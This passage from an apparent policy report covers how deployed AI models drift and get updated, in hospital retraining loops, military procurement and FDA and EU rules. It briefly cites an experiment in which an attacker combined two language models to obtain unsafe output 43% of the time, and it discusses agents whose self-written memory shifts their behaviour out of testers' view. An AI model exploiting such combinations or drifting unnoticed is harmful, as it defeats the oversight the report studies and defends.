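1. A hospital trains a sepsis model on records from before it had any alerts. Of the patients with a certain pattern of symptoms, 40% developed sepsis, so the model gives such patients a risk of 40%.
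2. The model raises an alert at 20%. Doctors treat these patients early, and only 10% now develop sepsis.
3. The hospital retrains the model on the new records, and the model learns that the same symptoms mean a risk of 10%.
4. The new model raises no alert. Doctors stop treating these patients early, and the share who develop sepsis returns to 40%.
5. The next retraining restores the estimate of 40%, and the cycle begins again.

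Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that repeatedly retraining a model on outcomes influenced by its predictions can make those predictions alternate between two values forever, or settle on a value that already includes the effect of acting on them. Suppose a patient's untreated risk is 50%, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads to treatment that lowers the actual risk by two thirds of a point. Successive models then predict 50%, 16.7%, 38.9% and 24.1%, and eventually settle at 30%.

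The model then appears perfectly calibrated, since 30% of such patients do have the outcome. But the doctor sees 30% instead of the untreated risk of 50% and gives a milder treatment than the patient needs.

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, a 2023 simulation published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. They varied how closely simulated doctors followed a model's advice and how well treatments worked. They kept sensitivity at 90%, so lower specificity means more false alarms for the same share of cases caught.

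- A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining on data shaped by its own use.
- A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury, because preventing kidney injury also prevented some deaths.
- When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The last result occurs because treating a patient in response to one model changes their condition before anyone acts on the other model's prediction. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that the hospital would then need fresh measurements, which can be costly or impractical. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that the researchers advised developers to simulate their updating strategy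 at each hospital before using it.

The figures show what could happen, not what has happened in a particular hospital. They depend on how often doctors follow the advice and how well the treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance. Retraining did improve the bed forecasts in the Perth emergency departments, but those tests used past records. No doctor had acted on the forecasts, so the tests can't show whether the loop would occur in live use.

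Retraining can also reinforce a prediction that helped cause the outcome it predicted. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't receive the machine and dies. After being retrained on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance. Its predictions match the deaths it helped to cause, so an accuracy check would not reveal the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can cause harm without losing accuracy, and that a fall in its ability to rank patients may be a sign of benefit.

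### Ways to break the feedback loop

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the scores for a random group of patients and retraining only on that group. These patients can still receive any treatment, as *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out, but their doctors decide without the model. The group has to be random. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't be used instead, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

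Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women whose scores are withheld face a higher risk because their doctors have less information about who needs aspirin. But if this group is too small, the next model will be less accurate for everyone else. Under simplified assumptions, the total harm grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients means at most about four times the harm. If the hospital never updates the model, or updates it on treated patients, the harm grows in proportion to N. The argument for withholding scores is therefore strongest in large health systems.

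Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, correct the measured performance instead of withholding alerts. In the sepsis example used earlier, 100 patients have an alert, early treatment prevents 30 cases, and the hospital records only 10. If the hospital can estimate the 30 prevented cases, it can add them back:

share of alerts that were right = (10 + 30) / 100 = 40%

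In simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. But the hospital has to know how well the treatment works and account for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can prove that it has done so.

Theory has since become somewhat more optimistic about retraining itself. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of the outcome, s, doesn't depend on the model. If f is the current prediction and β the strength of the model's influence, the next prediction is:

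f_next = (s + βf) / (1 + δ)

The developer can make retraining settle, however strong the model's influence, by choosing a penalty on large predictions, δ, such that 1 + δ exceeds the size of β. The resulting prediction can still be badly wrong. For example, with s = 50%, β = −1.5 and δ = 1, it settles at about 14%.

Hardt also shows how to recover s from three successive models. With no penalty, the models in the earlier example predict 50%, 16.7% and 38.9%, so β is (38.9 − 16.7) / (16.7 − 50), or about −2/3. That makes s equal to 16.7 + (2/3 × 50), or 50%, which is the untreated risk. The calculation works only if s and β stay the same between updates, so a new treatment or a change in doctors' trust in the model would invalidate it.

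### How long to wait between updates

Frequent updates keep errors low, but each one costs money and needs testing. Suppose the monthly cost of a model's excess errors starts at zero after an update and grows by d every month, and each update costs K. If the operator updates every T months, the average monthly cost is:

C(T) = dT/2 + K/T

The average cost is lowest where its derivative, d/2 − K/T², is zero, so the best interval is T = √(2K/d). For example, if d = 0.1 and K = 5, with costs in thousands of dollars, T is 10 months and the average cost is $1,000 a month. Updating every 5 or every 20 months raises it to $1,250, so using a rough estimate of the interval adds little to the cost.

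*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) simulated different retraining schedules over five years of emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital. Weekly retraining gave an average error of 2.57 beds a day. Without retraining, the model's excess error over the weekly version grew from about 0.3 beds in 2019 to 8.8 in 2024, or roughly 0.16 beds a month. The table shows how well the formula's straight line fits this case by comparing the excess error that this rate implies with the actual result.

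| Retraining interval | Excess implied by steady growth (beds) | Actual excess (beds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 months | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 2.9 | 3.3 |

Retraining every two years did slightly better than retraining every year, which could not happen if errors grew steadily. Most of the drift came after January 2022, during Western Australia's first large Covid wave, so the timing of an update could matter as much as the interval between updates. Williams and colleagues also studied an adult hospital, where models retrained every three months ranked patients no better than models retrained every six months.

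The team recommends that the children's hospital retrain its model at least once a month. A full retraining took about five minutes on the hospital's computers, but checking each new version may take much more work. If avoiding that work is worth as much to the hospital as avoiding a two-bed error for a month, then K = 2 and, with d = 0.16, the best interval is five months.

The formula assumes that excess error grows steadily, so it doesn't fit a sudden shift. If a new guideline causes errors that cost 3 a month, and it takes effect at a random point in a 10-month update cycle, the operator loses 15 on average before the next scheduled update, while an immediate update would have cost 5. The formula also assumes that every update removes all the excess error, but in the first weeks after a shift there may be too few new cases to learn from. A schedule therefore works best as a maximum interval,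 with extra updates when monitoring detects a change or a new rule takes effect.

### When the vendor decides

An operator that uses a model through a vendor's service can't always choose how long it has to test a replacement. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, which leaves little time for some medical tests. If a hospital uses the model to predict death within 30 days, only patients from the first 30 days of the notice period will have known outcomes by the end of it. Testing on archived patient records is quicker but misses recent changes.

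If every version lasted about 14 months, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, an operator with a five-year contract would go through four forced replacements.

A hosted model's behaviour can also change without notice. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The measure is strict, since extra text around correct code can stop it from running, but a customer's software would have failed either way. They also cite Anthropic's account of three faults in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. A customer who sees only the answers can't easily tell whether a difference comes from a change to the weights, safety rules or servers, or from chance. A small daily regression test would at least reveal large changes.

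Governments can remove a model too. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026. The models became available again 19 days later, on 1 July. A hospital using either one would have needed a substitute immediately, even if it had planned carefully for retirements.

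An organisation that holds a model's weights on its own machines can repeat a failed case on exactly the same model, test a replacement for as long as necessary and go back to the old version if the new one fails. It can also use the warning signals that Sheng and Lu studied, which require access to the model's internal calculations.

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model has to supply the computers, the security and every update itself, and it can't obtain the weights of most leading commercial models. Nothing forces it to replace a model that has become unsafe, whereas a vendor's forced replacement brings newer knowledge, though not always better resistance to attack. Some operators may do best with a hosted model for daily work and a smaller one on their own machines as a backup. The backup needs the same regression tests as the main model, run in advance, because there would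 be no time for them during a sudden withdrawal.

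## Evidence from defence programmes and the battlefield

Public evidence on how military AI ages consists mostly of strategy papers, studies of procurement rules and reports from the field. Armed forces rarely publish error rates, so there is little to compare with the nine years of test data on kidney-injury models from US veterans' hospitals. The documents show what defence ministries intend and where their procedures have gaps, but they are weak evidence of how fast any particular model gets worse.

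### Platforms that outlive their models

Until recently, European armed forces accepted that acquiring a major system would take 10 to 20 years, and a large ship or vehicle may then serve for decades. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) call the mismatch between these timescales and the pace of software the "lifecycle paradox".

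| Part of the system | How quickly it changes |
|---|---|
| Mechanical structure of a large platform | Over decades |
| Electronics, computers and sensors | Over several years |
| Software, including AI models | Within days to weeks |

In one example, a system certified in 2025 will have to carry models trained on data from 2040 without repeating full certification. If the operator keeps the 2025 model, it will encounter vehicles and countermeasures developed after its training ended, but replacing it means that the 2025 test results no longer describe the system in use.

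Sofia and colleagues propose incremental certification, in which the developer divides the system into modules with documented interfaces and records which tests and components support each safety claim. When one module changes, assessors re-examine only the claims that depend on it. A new target-recognition model on an armoured vehicle would need fresh evidence about recognition and every function that uses its output, but not about unrelated systems such as the brakes.

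The method depends on knowing how far the effects of a change can spread, which is hard to establish for learned components. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which two language models each complied with fewer than 3% of an attacker's requests, but the attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining them. The experiment shows that testing a replacement model by itself is not enough, although the 43% figure is not an estimate for a military system because the attacker chose the combination deliberately.

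Incremental certification is also some years away. The fortiss timetable puts demonstrations in 2027 to 2029 and validation under realistic conditions in 2029 to 2030. The institute offers to build such demonstrators, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as solvable by engineering.

Armed forces also have less freedom than hospitals to switch off an ageing model. Michigan's hospital could stop its sepsis alerts and rely on its staff. Sofia and colleagues point out that in combat, stopping can itself be a mission failure, so a system may have to keep working in a degraded state. They want systems that can adjust their risk tolerance while running. For example, a recognition system could request human confirmation more often when its surroundings no longer resemble its training data.

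### Two views of how fast to update

The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The strategy orders the department's AI office to arrange with vendors so that the department can use their latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

The strategy's main reason is that commercial models are improving so quickly that the armed forces should not work with versions that are "months or years old". There is a good case for this. An adversary can use a publicly released model on the day it comes out. An old model also becomes less safe because attackers keep learning about it, as the malware and jailbreak data show. And a department that replaces models every month will have the staff and procedures to replace one in an emergency.

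A test result describes the version that was tested. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and the research organisations MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, note that a small change in a model's input can cause a large change in its output, and that there is usually no theory to predict where this will happen. Good results from one version are therefore a poor guarantee that the next will perform well.

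They recommend strict control of versions and configurations, monitoring during use, and reassessment at regular intervals, after every major change and whenever an unexpected risk appears. Freezing the version between assessments also lets crews learn its weaknesses, lets investigators repeat a failure on the same model, and prevents updates from introducing unnoticed regressions.

Thirty days is short for some of these tests. A unit that runs 10 live trials a day completes 300 in a month, and even if every trial succeeded, the results would only rule out failure rates above about 1%. That may be good enough for a logistics tool but not for one that identifies targets. Simulations can supply many more trials, if they resemble field conditions closely enough.

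Kapusta and colleagues want to collect the evidence on safety, security, law and performance in a single argument, so that developers don't have to repeat tests for separate offices. They don't oppose speed, and the disagreement is over how much evidence an update needs before it goes into service. The January strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

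That judgement can be right for one use and wrong for another. Let g be the daily benefit of the new model over the old one, L the number of days that testing takes, p the chance that testing finds a serious fault, and H the harm the fault would have done in service. Testing first is worth the delay when:

pH > gL

If testing takes 90 days and has a 5% chance of finding such a fault, it is worthwhile when the fault would do enough harm to cancel out more than 1,800 days, or about five years, of the new model's benefit. A fault that makes a targeting system mistake ambulances for rocket launchers could easily do that much harm, but a fault in a program that summarises documents seldom will.

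Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, turns this idea into a proposal for three levels of certification.

| Use | Proposed certification |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, document summaries, administration | Automated checks within 72 hours |
| Intelligence aids, logistics, predictive maintenance | A 15-day review that builds on another service's certification |
| Targeting, autonomous weapons, combat systems | A full assurance case before a joint authority |

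The first two levels would fit within 30 days. Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, sets no deadline for the third. Nobody has tried the scheme, and he gives no cost estimate. He expects the services to resist giving up their own certification powers.

### How the 30-day target has fared

Courtney says existing procedures can't meet the target. Before software may run on a military network, an official must grant it an "authority to operate", which routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. An Army system approved for office networks needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it on disconnected devices in the field. The strategy created a monthly board that can waive some requirements, but Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise.

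The department's own chat platform, GenAI.mil, illustrates these delays. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would follow soon. In June, the new expected date for ChatGPT was early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes months of the wait to security testing.

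Almost nine months passed between the first announcement and ChatGPT's arrival, but that was the time needed to add a vendor. The target concerns the time between a model's release and its use, which could be much shorter once the vendor is on the platform. The rollout therefore doesn't show whether the department can meet the target for later versions. Courtney suggests authorising GenAI.mil as a whole instead of each model separately, which would help shorten the time between release and use.

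A second case is the US defence department's replacement of Anthropic's models in its classified systems. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department rejected the terms and, around the end of February 2026, declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed. A federal district judge ruled against the department in August, while another lawsuit was still before an appeals court. On 10 September, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors and said he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

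Replacing one vendor's models took more than six months, even with an order from the top, although some important systems had moved much earlier. Michael's lesson, which also applies to ageing, was that the department had relied on a single model and would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind its competitors. He now wants to use several vendors at once.

Michael also said that users of Maven, a military intelligence system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both. These are second-hand impressions from an official in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and he gave no test results.

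Restrictions on use can keep people from getting the full benefit of a recent model. Another US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the gap to GenAI.mil's restrictions, which prevented users from building agents or connecting the models to their email. A newer model under the same restrictions would probably have closed only part of that gap.

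### Missing triggers in the purchasing rules

A buyer can specify in the plans for a new system what counts as a sign of ageing and who must act on it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether US rules tell buyers to do this. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the defence department's main procedure for buying software, and the related policies and guidance.

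Real programmes take years and their records are seldom public, so Lugo and Davis invented two. The first is an AI system that combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, and runs close to the front with an unreliable connection. The second is conventional software that calculates fuel-saving flight plans. They took both through the planning stage and rated the guidance on five subjects as "explicit", "partial" or "absent". The flight planner served as a control, so where the guidance was good enough for it but not for the targeting system, the gap had to do with AI.

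For the targeting system, only testing and evaluation was rated "explicit", and that rating depended on guidance outside the core rules. Data, cybersecurity, human oversight and lifecycle management were all rated "partial".

Lifecycle management covers what happens after delivery. A White House memorandum on buying AI already supports continued testing, the ability to return to the previous version, and performance standards that a new version must meet. But the rules do not define how much the incoming data may change, how far performance may fall before the model needs retraining, or which changes require reauthorisation. Lugo and Davis fear that programme offices will treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs.

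They want each programme's support plan to define what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed authorisation. For a vehicle-recognition model, a buyer might require retraining when accuracy on a monthly sample of labelled images falls below 90% twice in a row, and a new authorisation whenever the weights change. The numbers would differ between systems, but someone has to choose them before performance first declines, because afterwards there is more pressure to explain the decline away.

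The rules also do not clearly require a programme to record which data, weights, software and settings produced each release. Without that record, investigators may be unable to tell whether a targeting error came from a software flaw, poisoned training data or a faulty component from a supplier. The operator may also be unable to restore the last version that worked.

One author with experience in defence procurement assigned all the ratings, so another expert might have rated differently. The study covers only planning, and a capable programme office could fill the gaps itself. It describes the rules as of November 2025, before the 30-day target existed. Faster updating makes the missing triggers more important, because a programme that receives a new model every month must decide each time whether the old authorisation is still valid.

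### When the version number stays the same

Revalidating after every change works only if somebody notices the change. Changes are harder to notice in an agent, a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps and often keeps a memory between sessions. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing.

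Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions that hold less well for agents. One is that test evidence remains valid until someone declares a change to the system. But an agent's behaviour can change through its prompts, tools or memory while the model version stays the same.

The weights are still frozen, but the agent writes its own memory, and that memory is part of the model's input. An agent can therefore cause its own covariate shift.

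In one scenario, an agent maintains a picture of shipping in an area and passes it from one watch officer to the next. It stores its own guesses alongside sightings without marking which is which. After some weeks, a new officer can't tell how much of the picture comes from sightings. The version log shows no change, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would restore the tested state, but it would remove the continuity between watches that made the agent useful.

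The scenarios are hypothetical, and the argument rests on studies of agents outside the armed forces. The argument is good evidence that version control is not enough on its own for agents with a lasting memory. How fast a military agent would drift, and how much harm that would do, is unknown.

To detect such drift, testers first have to know how much an agent's behaviour varies without it. Suppose an agent chooses an acceptable plan in 18 of 20 runs before deployment and in 16 of 20 runs six months later. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is about 11, so chance could easily explain it. If the success rates were the same but each test had 100 runs, the standard error would fall to 5 points and the decline would be much harder to attribute to chance.

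One remedy that Richard and colleagues discuss is a frozen twin, a copy of the agent with its certified model, settings and starting memory. The operator regularly gives the twin a sample of live inputs and compares its answers with those of the agent in service. If the answers differ by more than their normal variation, the agent's accumulated memory is a likely cause. The comparison can't show that the outside world has changed, since both copies may make the same mistakes about a new type of ship. Someone still has to check the answers against what was really there to detect such changes.

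Testers can also change only the agent's memory to find out which entries affect its decisions. They can trace a bad entry to its source only if the agent recorded the source when it stored the entry, which few systems do. Where testing can't settle the matter, Richard and colleagues recommend attaching an expiry condition to the evidence and making a named person responsible for acting on it.

### Adaptation in Ukraine

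Models used in combat have to handle camouflage, decoys and jamming, which office software does not. Sofia and colleagues conclude from field experience in Ukraine that quick changes to software and to the behaviour of autonomous systems can influence the fighting within months rather than years. That is a loose estimate of how soon an update can make a difference. They give no figure for how long a recognition model stays accurate after the enemy changes its camouflage.

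Their one example of an effect is AI navigation for drones, which they associate with substantial improvements in mission effectiveness, but they give no figure. The improvement comes from adding a new ability, so it is weak evidence of how an existing model ages.

Even exact success rates would be hard to interpret, because they combine several causes. Suppose 80% of drones reach the target area and the recognition model finds the target in 75% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 60%. If jamming cuts the share that arrive to 40%, overall success falls to 30%. It also falls to 30% if the share that arrive stays at 80% but new camouflage halves the recognition rate. Retraining the recognition model would help only in the second case. To measure the model's ageing separately, an army would need a temporal hold-out test on labelled footage from successive months.

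The length of the enemy's cycle determines how quickly an update has to arrive. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every T days, each change defeats the current model, and the army needs L days to field a new one. The model is then out of date for this share of the time:

share of time out of date = L / T, or 100% if L is at least T

If conditions change every 90 days, an army that takes 30 days to respond has an outdated model a third of the time. If authorisation alone takes three months, every update arrives too late.

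The Pentagon's 30-day target would not guarantee a faster response to changes on the battlefield, because the 30 days start when a vendor releases a model. In battle, the delay starts when the enemy repaints its vehicles. The army then has to notice the change, collect and label new images, retrain its recognition model, test it and get it onto drones that may have no reliable connection.

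## Rules on changing, monitoring and retiring deployed models

Outside the armed forces, too, getting permission for an update can take longer than training it. A manufacturer that leaves its model unchanged usually avoids a new regulatory review, so the law may give it an incentive not to update. The strength of this incentive depends on what the law requires when a model changes and when it stays the same.

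### How a US change control plan works

Most AI medical devices need the FDA's permission before sale in the United States, and again before any change that could significantly affect their safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created a way round the second step. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts:

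1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and what results the new version must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance gives the hypothetical example of an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing many more unstable patients. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but the original model might, for example, have a sensitivity of 90%, and the plan might allow a loss of less than 2 percentage points.

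The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on patients whose data were not used for training. False alarms fall significantly. Sensitivity is 89.5%, with a confidence interval from 88.4% to 90.6%. The whole interval is above 88%, so the new version passes. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version. With fewer test patients, the interval might have started at 87.5%, and the same model would have failed.

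The manufacturer has to compare the new version with the original device. If it compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could each lose 1.5 points and still pass, and the monitor would end up 7.5 points worse than the original.

A plan covers only the changes and tests it describes. If the retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains its ventilator software as planned but still needs a new application, because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

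*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or for replacing the model. If a device runs on a vendor's hosted language model and the vendor retires that model, the manufacturer may therefore need to submit a new application for the replacement.

### An update made under a plan

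The program Fibresolve helps doctors use CT scans to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, developed under a change control plan. Version 1 uses only the scan, and version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

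The researchers, some of whom work for IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The plan allowed either measure to fall by up to 10 points, so version 2 passed. The two versions disagreed about only 10 patients. The published figures imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and introduced two new ones.

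The patient data date from 2005 to 2018. The test shows that version 2 is no worse than version 1 on those patients, but not how well either version works on patients and scanners in 2026. If both versions had aged equally, the comparison would have given the same result. So a manufacturer can follow its plan exactly without finding out whether its device has aged.

### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for predetermined change control plans among 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 devices (5.4%) had one (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Public documents mentioned all the recommended elements for 72% of the plans. The other plans may also have included every element, since manufacturers don't publish everything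 they submit to the FDA.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had a plan. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because if both were right, only 15 of the 43 plans would date from 2023 and 2025 together. In both counts, the large majority of new devices had no plan.

Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their models. Others may not know at launch which changes they will need. For example, a plan can't cover a disease that nobody has described yet.

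Manufacturers have also sought to exempt computer-aided detection devices from premarket review, but the FDA denied the petition, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*. A manufacturer still needs either a predetermined change control plan or a new application to make a significant change to such a device.

### US policy on performance in use

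FDA clearance of a device does not expire. The manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event. A manufacturer that never changes its model can therefore meet its reporting duties without measuring whether the model has aged.

The FDA has taken two non-binding steps to address this gap. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for detecting data drift after sale. In September 2025 the FDA also asked the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in use.

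The guidance on change control plans goes further by suggesting that manufacturers explain how they will monitor the updated device, or why monitoring is unnecessary, and whether they have criteria for going back to an earlier version. Only manufacturers that apply for a plan face these questions, so companies that intend to update their models get more scrutiny of their monitoring than those that don't.

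Afdideh and colleagues find that neither US nor EU rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, or how large a decline is acceptable. Rotalinti and colleagues, reporting the views of the UK regulator's expert group, explain that regulators usually leave continuous monitoring of devices to manufacturers and use audits and other means to check that it takes place.

### Monitoring under the EU's AI Act

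The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for certain listed sensitive uses, such as helping judges research and apply the law. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This duty applies even if the model never changes.

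The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 72, which contains the monitoring duty, was not postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system were, so the duty should have no practical effect before those dates.

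The Omnibus also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. This gives providers more flexibility, but two companies with similar devices could choose very different thresholds for action.

### Systems already on the market

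Article 111 exempts many older systems. Under the amended wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers identical units sold after the date, as long as the company lawfully sold at least one before it.

Before the amendment, the exemption in *Article 111, EU AI Act* covered systems sold before 2 August 2026. The Omnibus therefore gave companies 16 more months to bring exempt systems for the listed uses to market, and two more years for AI in regulated products. The table shows how the rule applies to four invented systems.

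| High-risk system | First sold | Later change | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reader A | July 2028 | None | Never, under the current rules |
| Scan reader B | July 2028 | Significant redesign in 2030 | From the redesign |
| Scan reader C | September 2028 | None | From the first sale |
| Research tool for public courts | November 2027 | None | By 2 August 2030 |

The first three rows apply only to scan readers that are not intended for public authorities. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change. The Act does not define "public authority", so there is some doubt about whether public hospitals count.

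A company that retrains an older model also has to decide whether the change is significant. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". This is roughly a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Article 43(4) lets providers of systems that continue to learn after sale plan some changes in advance. But Afdideh and colleagues find that the meaning of "substantial modification" is still unclear and that no EU law offers a full equivalent of the US plan.

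Older systems never went through an assessment under the AI Act, so their providers could not list planned changes in one. In the recitals of the Omnibus, the exemption also lasts only while the design "remains unchanged", which seems stricter than the article itself. Only the article is binding, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against retraining.

### Does the exemption discourage updates?

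Critics can argue that the AI Act discourages companies from updating their models. Suppose an update would cost a company €200,000 and earn it €400,000. If the update counted as significant and so brought the system under the Act, at an extra cost of €500,000, the company would lose €300,000. Even if the company saw only a 50% chance of this, the expected total cost would be €450,000, so it would still be better off not updating the model. The company would count the benefit to patients only if customers paid for it.

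Defenders of the exemption can reply that a system needs new evidence when it changes significantly, because updates cause regressions. Minor updates don't end the exemption. If the rules applied to every old system at once, hospitals might lose useful devices while manufacturers waited for assessments. Competition also gives companies a reason to improve their products, regardless of the rules.

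The reply is fairly strong for medical devices, because the EU's 2017 medical-device regulation separately requires manufacturers to monitor their products and correct unsafe ones. It is weaker for private users of systems on the list of sensitive uses. A company that screens job applicants with an old model, for example, may have no comparable duty to measure the model's performance, and the 2030 deadline for public authorities doesn't apply to it.

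The incentive would be smaller if the exemption had an end date for everyone. The 2017 regulation let devices approved under older rules stay on sale as long as their design did not change significantly, but only until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device. The AI Act itself sets a deadline for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have to comply by 2 August 2027, even if they leave the models unchanged.

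How many updates the exemption will prevent is unknown, since the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

### Security support and its exclusions

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, requires manufacturers to fix security flaws in most commercial software and connected devices. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must support each product for at least five years, or for its expected period of use if that is shorter. Support should last longer for products that people can be expected to use for more than five years. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support will end.

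The Act excludes several kinds of product, including medical devices, most road vehicles, certified aircraft equipment, and products made exclusively for defence or national security. Services that run entirely in the cloud are generally outside its scope too. The table compares the Act's coverage with the AI Act's.

| System | High-risk duties under the AI Act | Support period under the Cyber Resilience Act |
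|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic device that needs outside assessment | From August 2028, unless exempt as an older system | No |
| Research tool for judges | From December 2027, with the 2030 deadline for older systems in public courts | Yes if installed, generally not if cloud-only |
| Research tool for law firms | No | Yes if installed, generally not if cloud-only |
| Farm-advice app | No | Yes if installed, generally not if cloud-only |
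| Exclusively military system | No | No |

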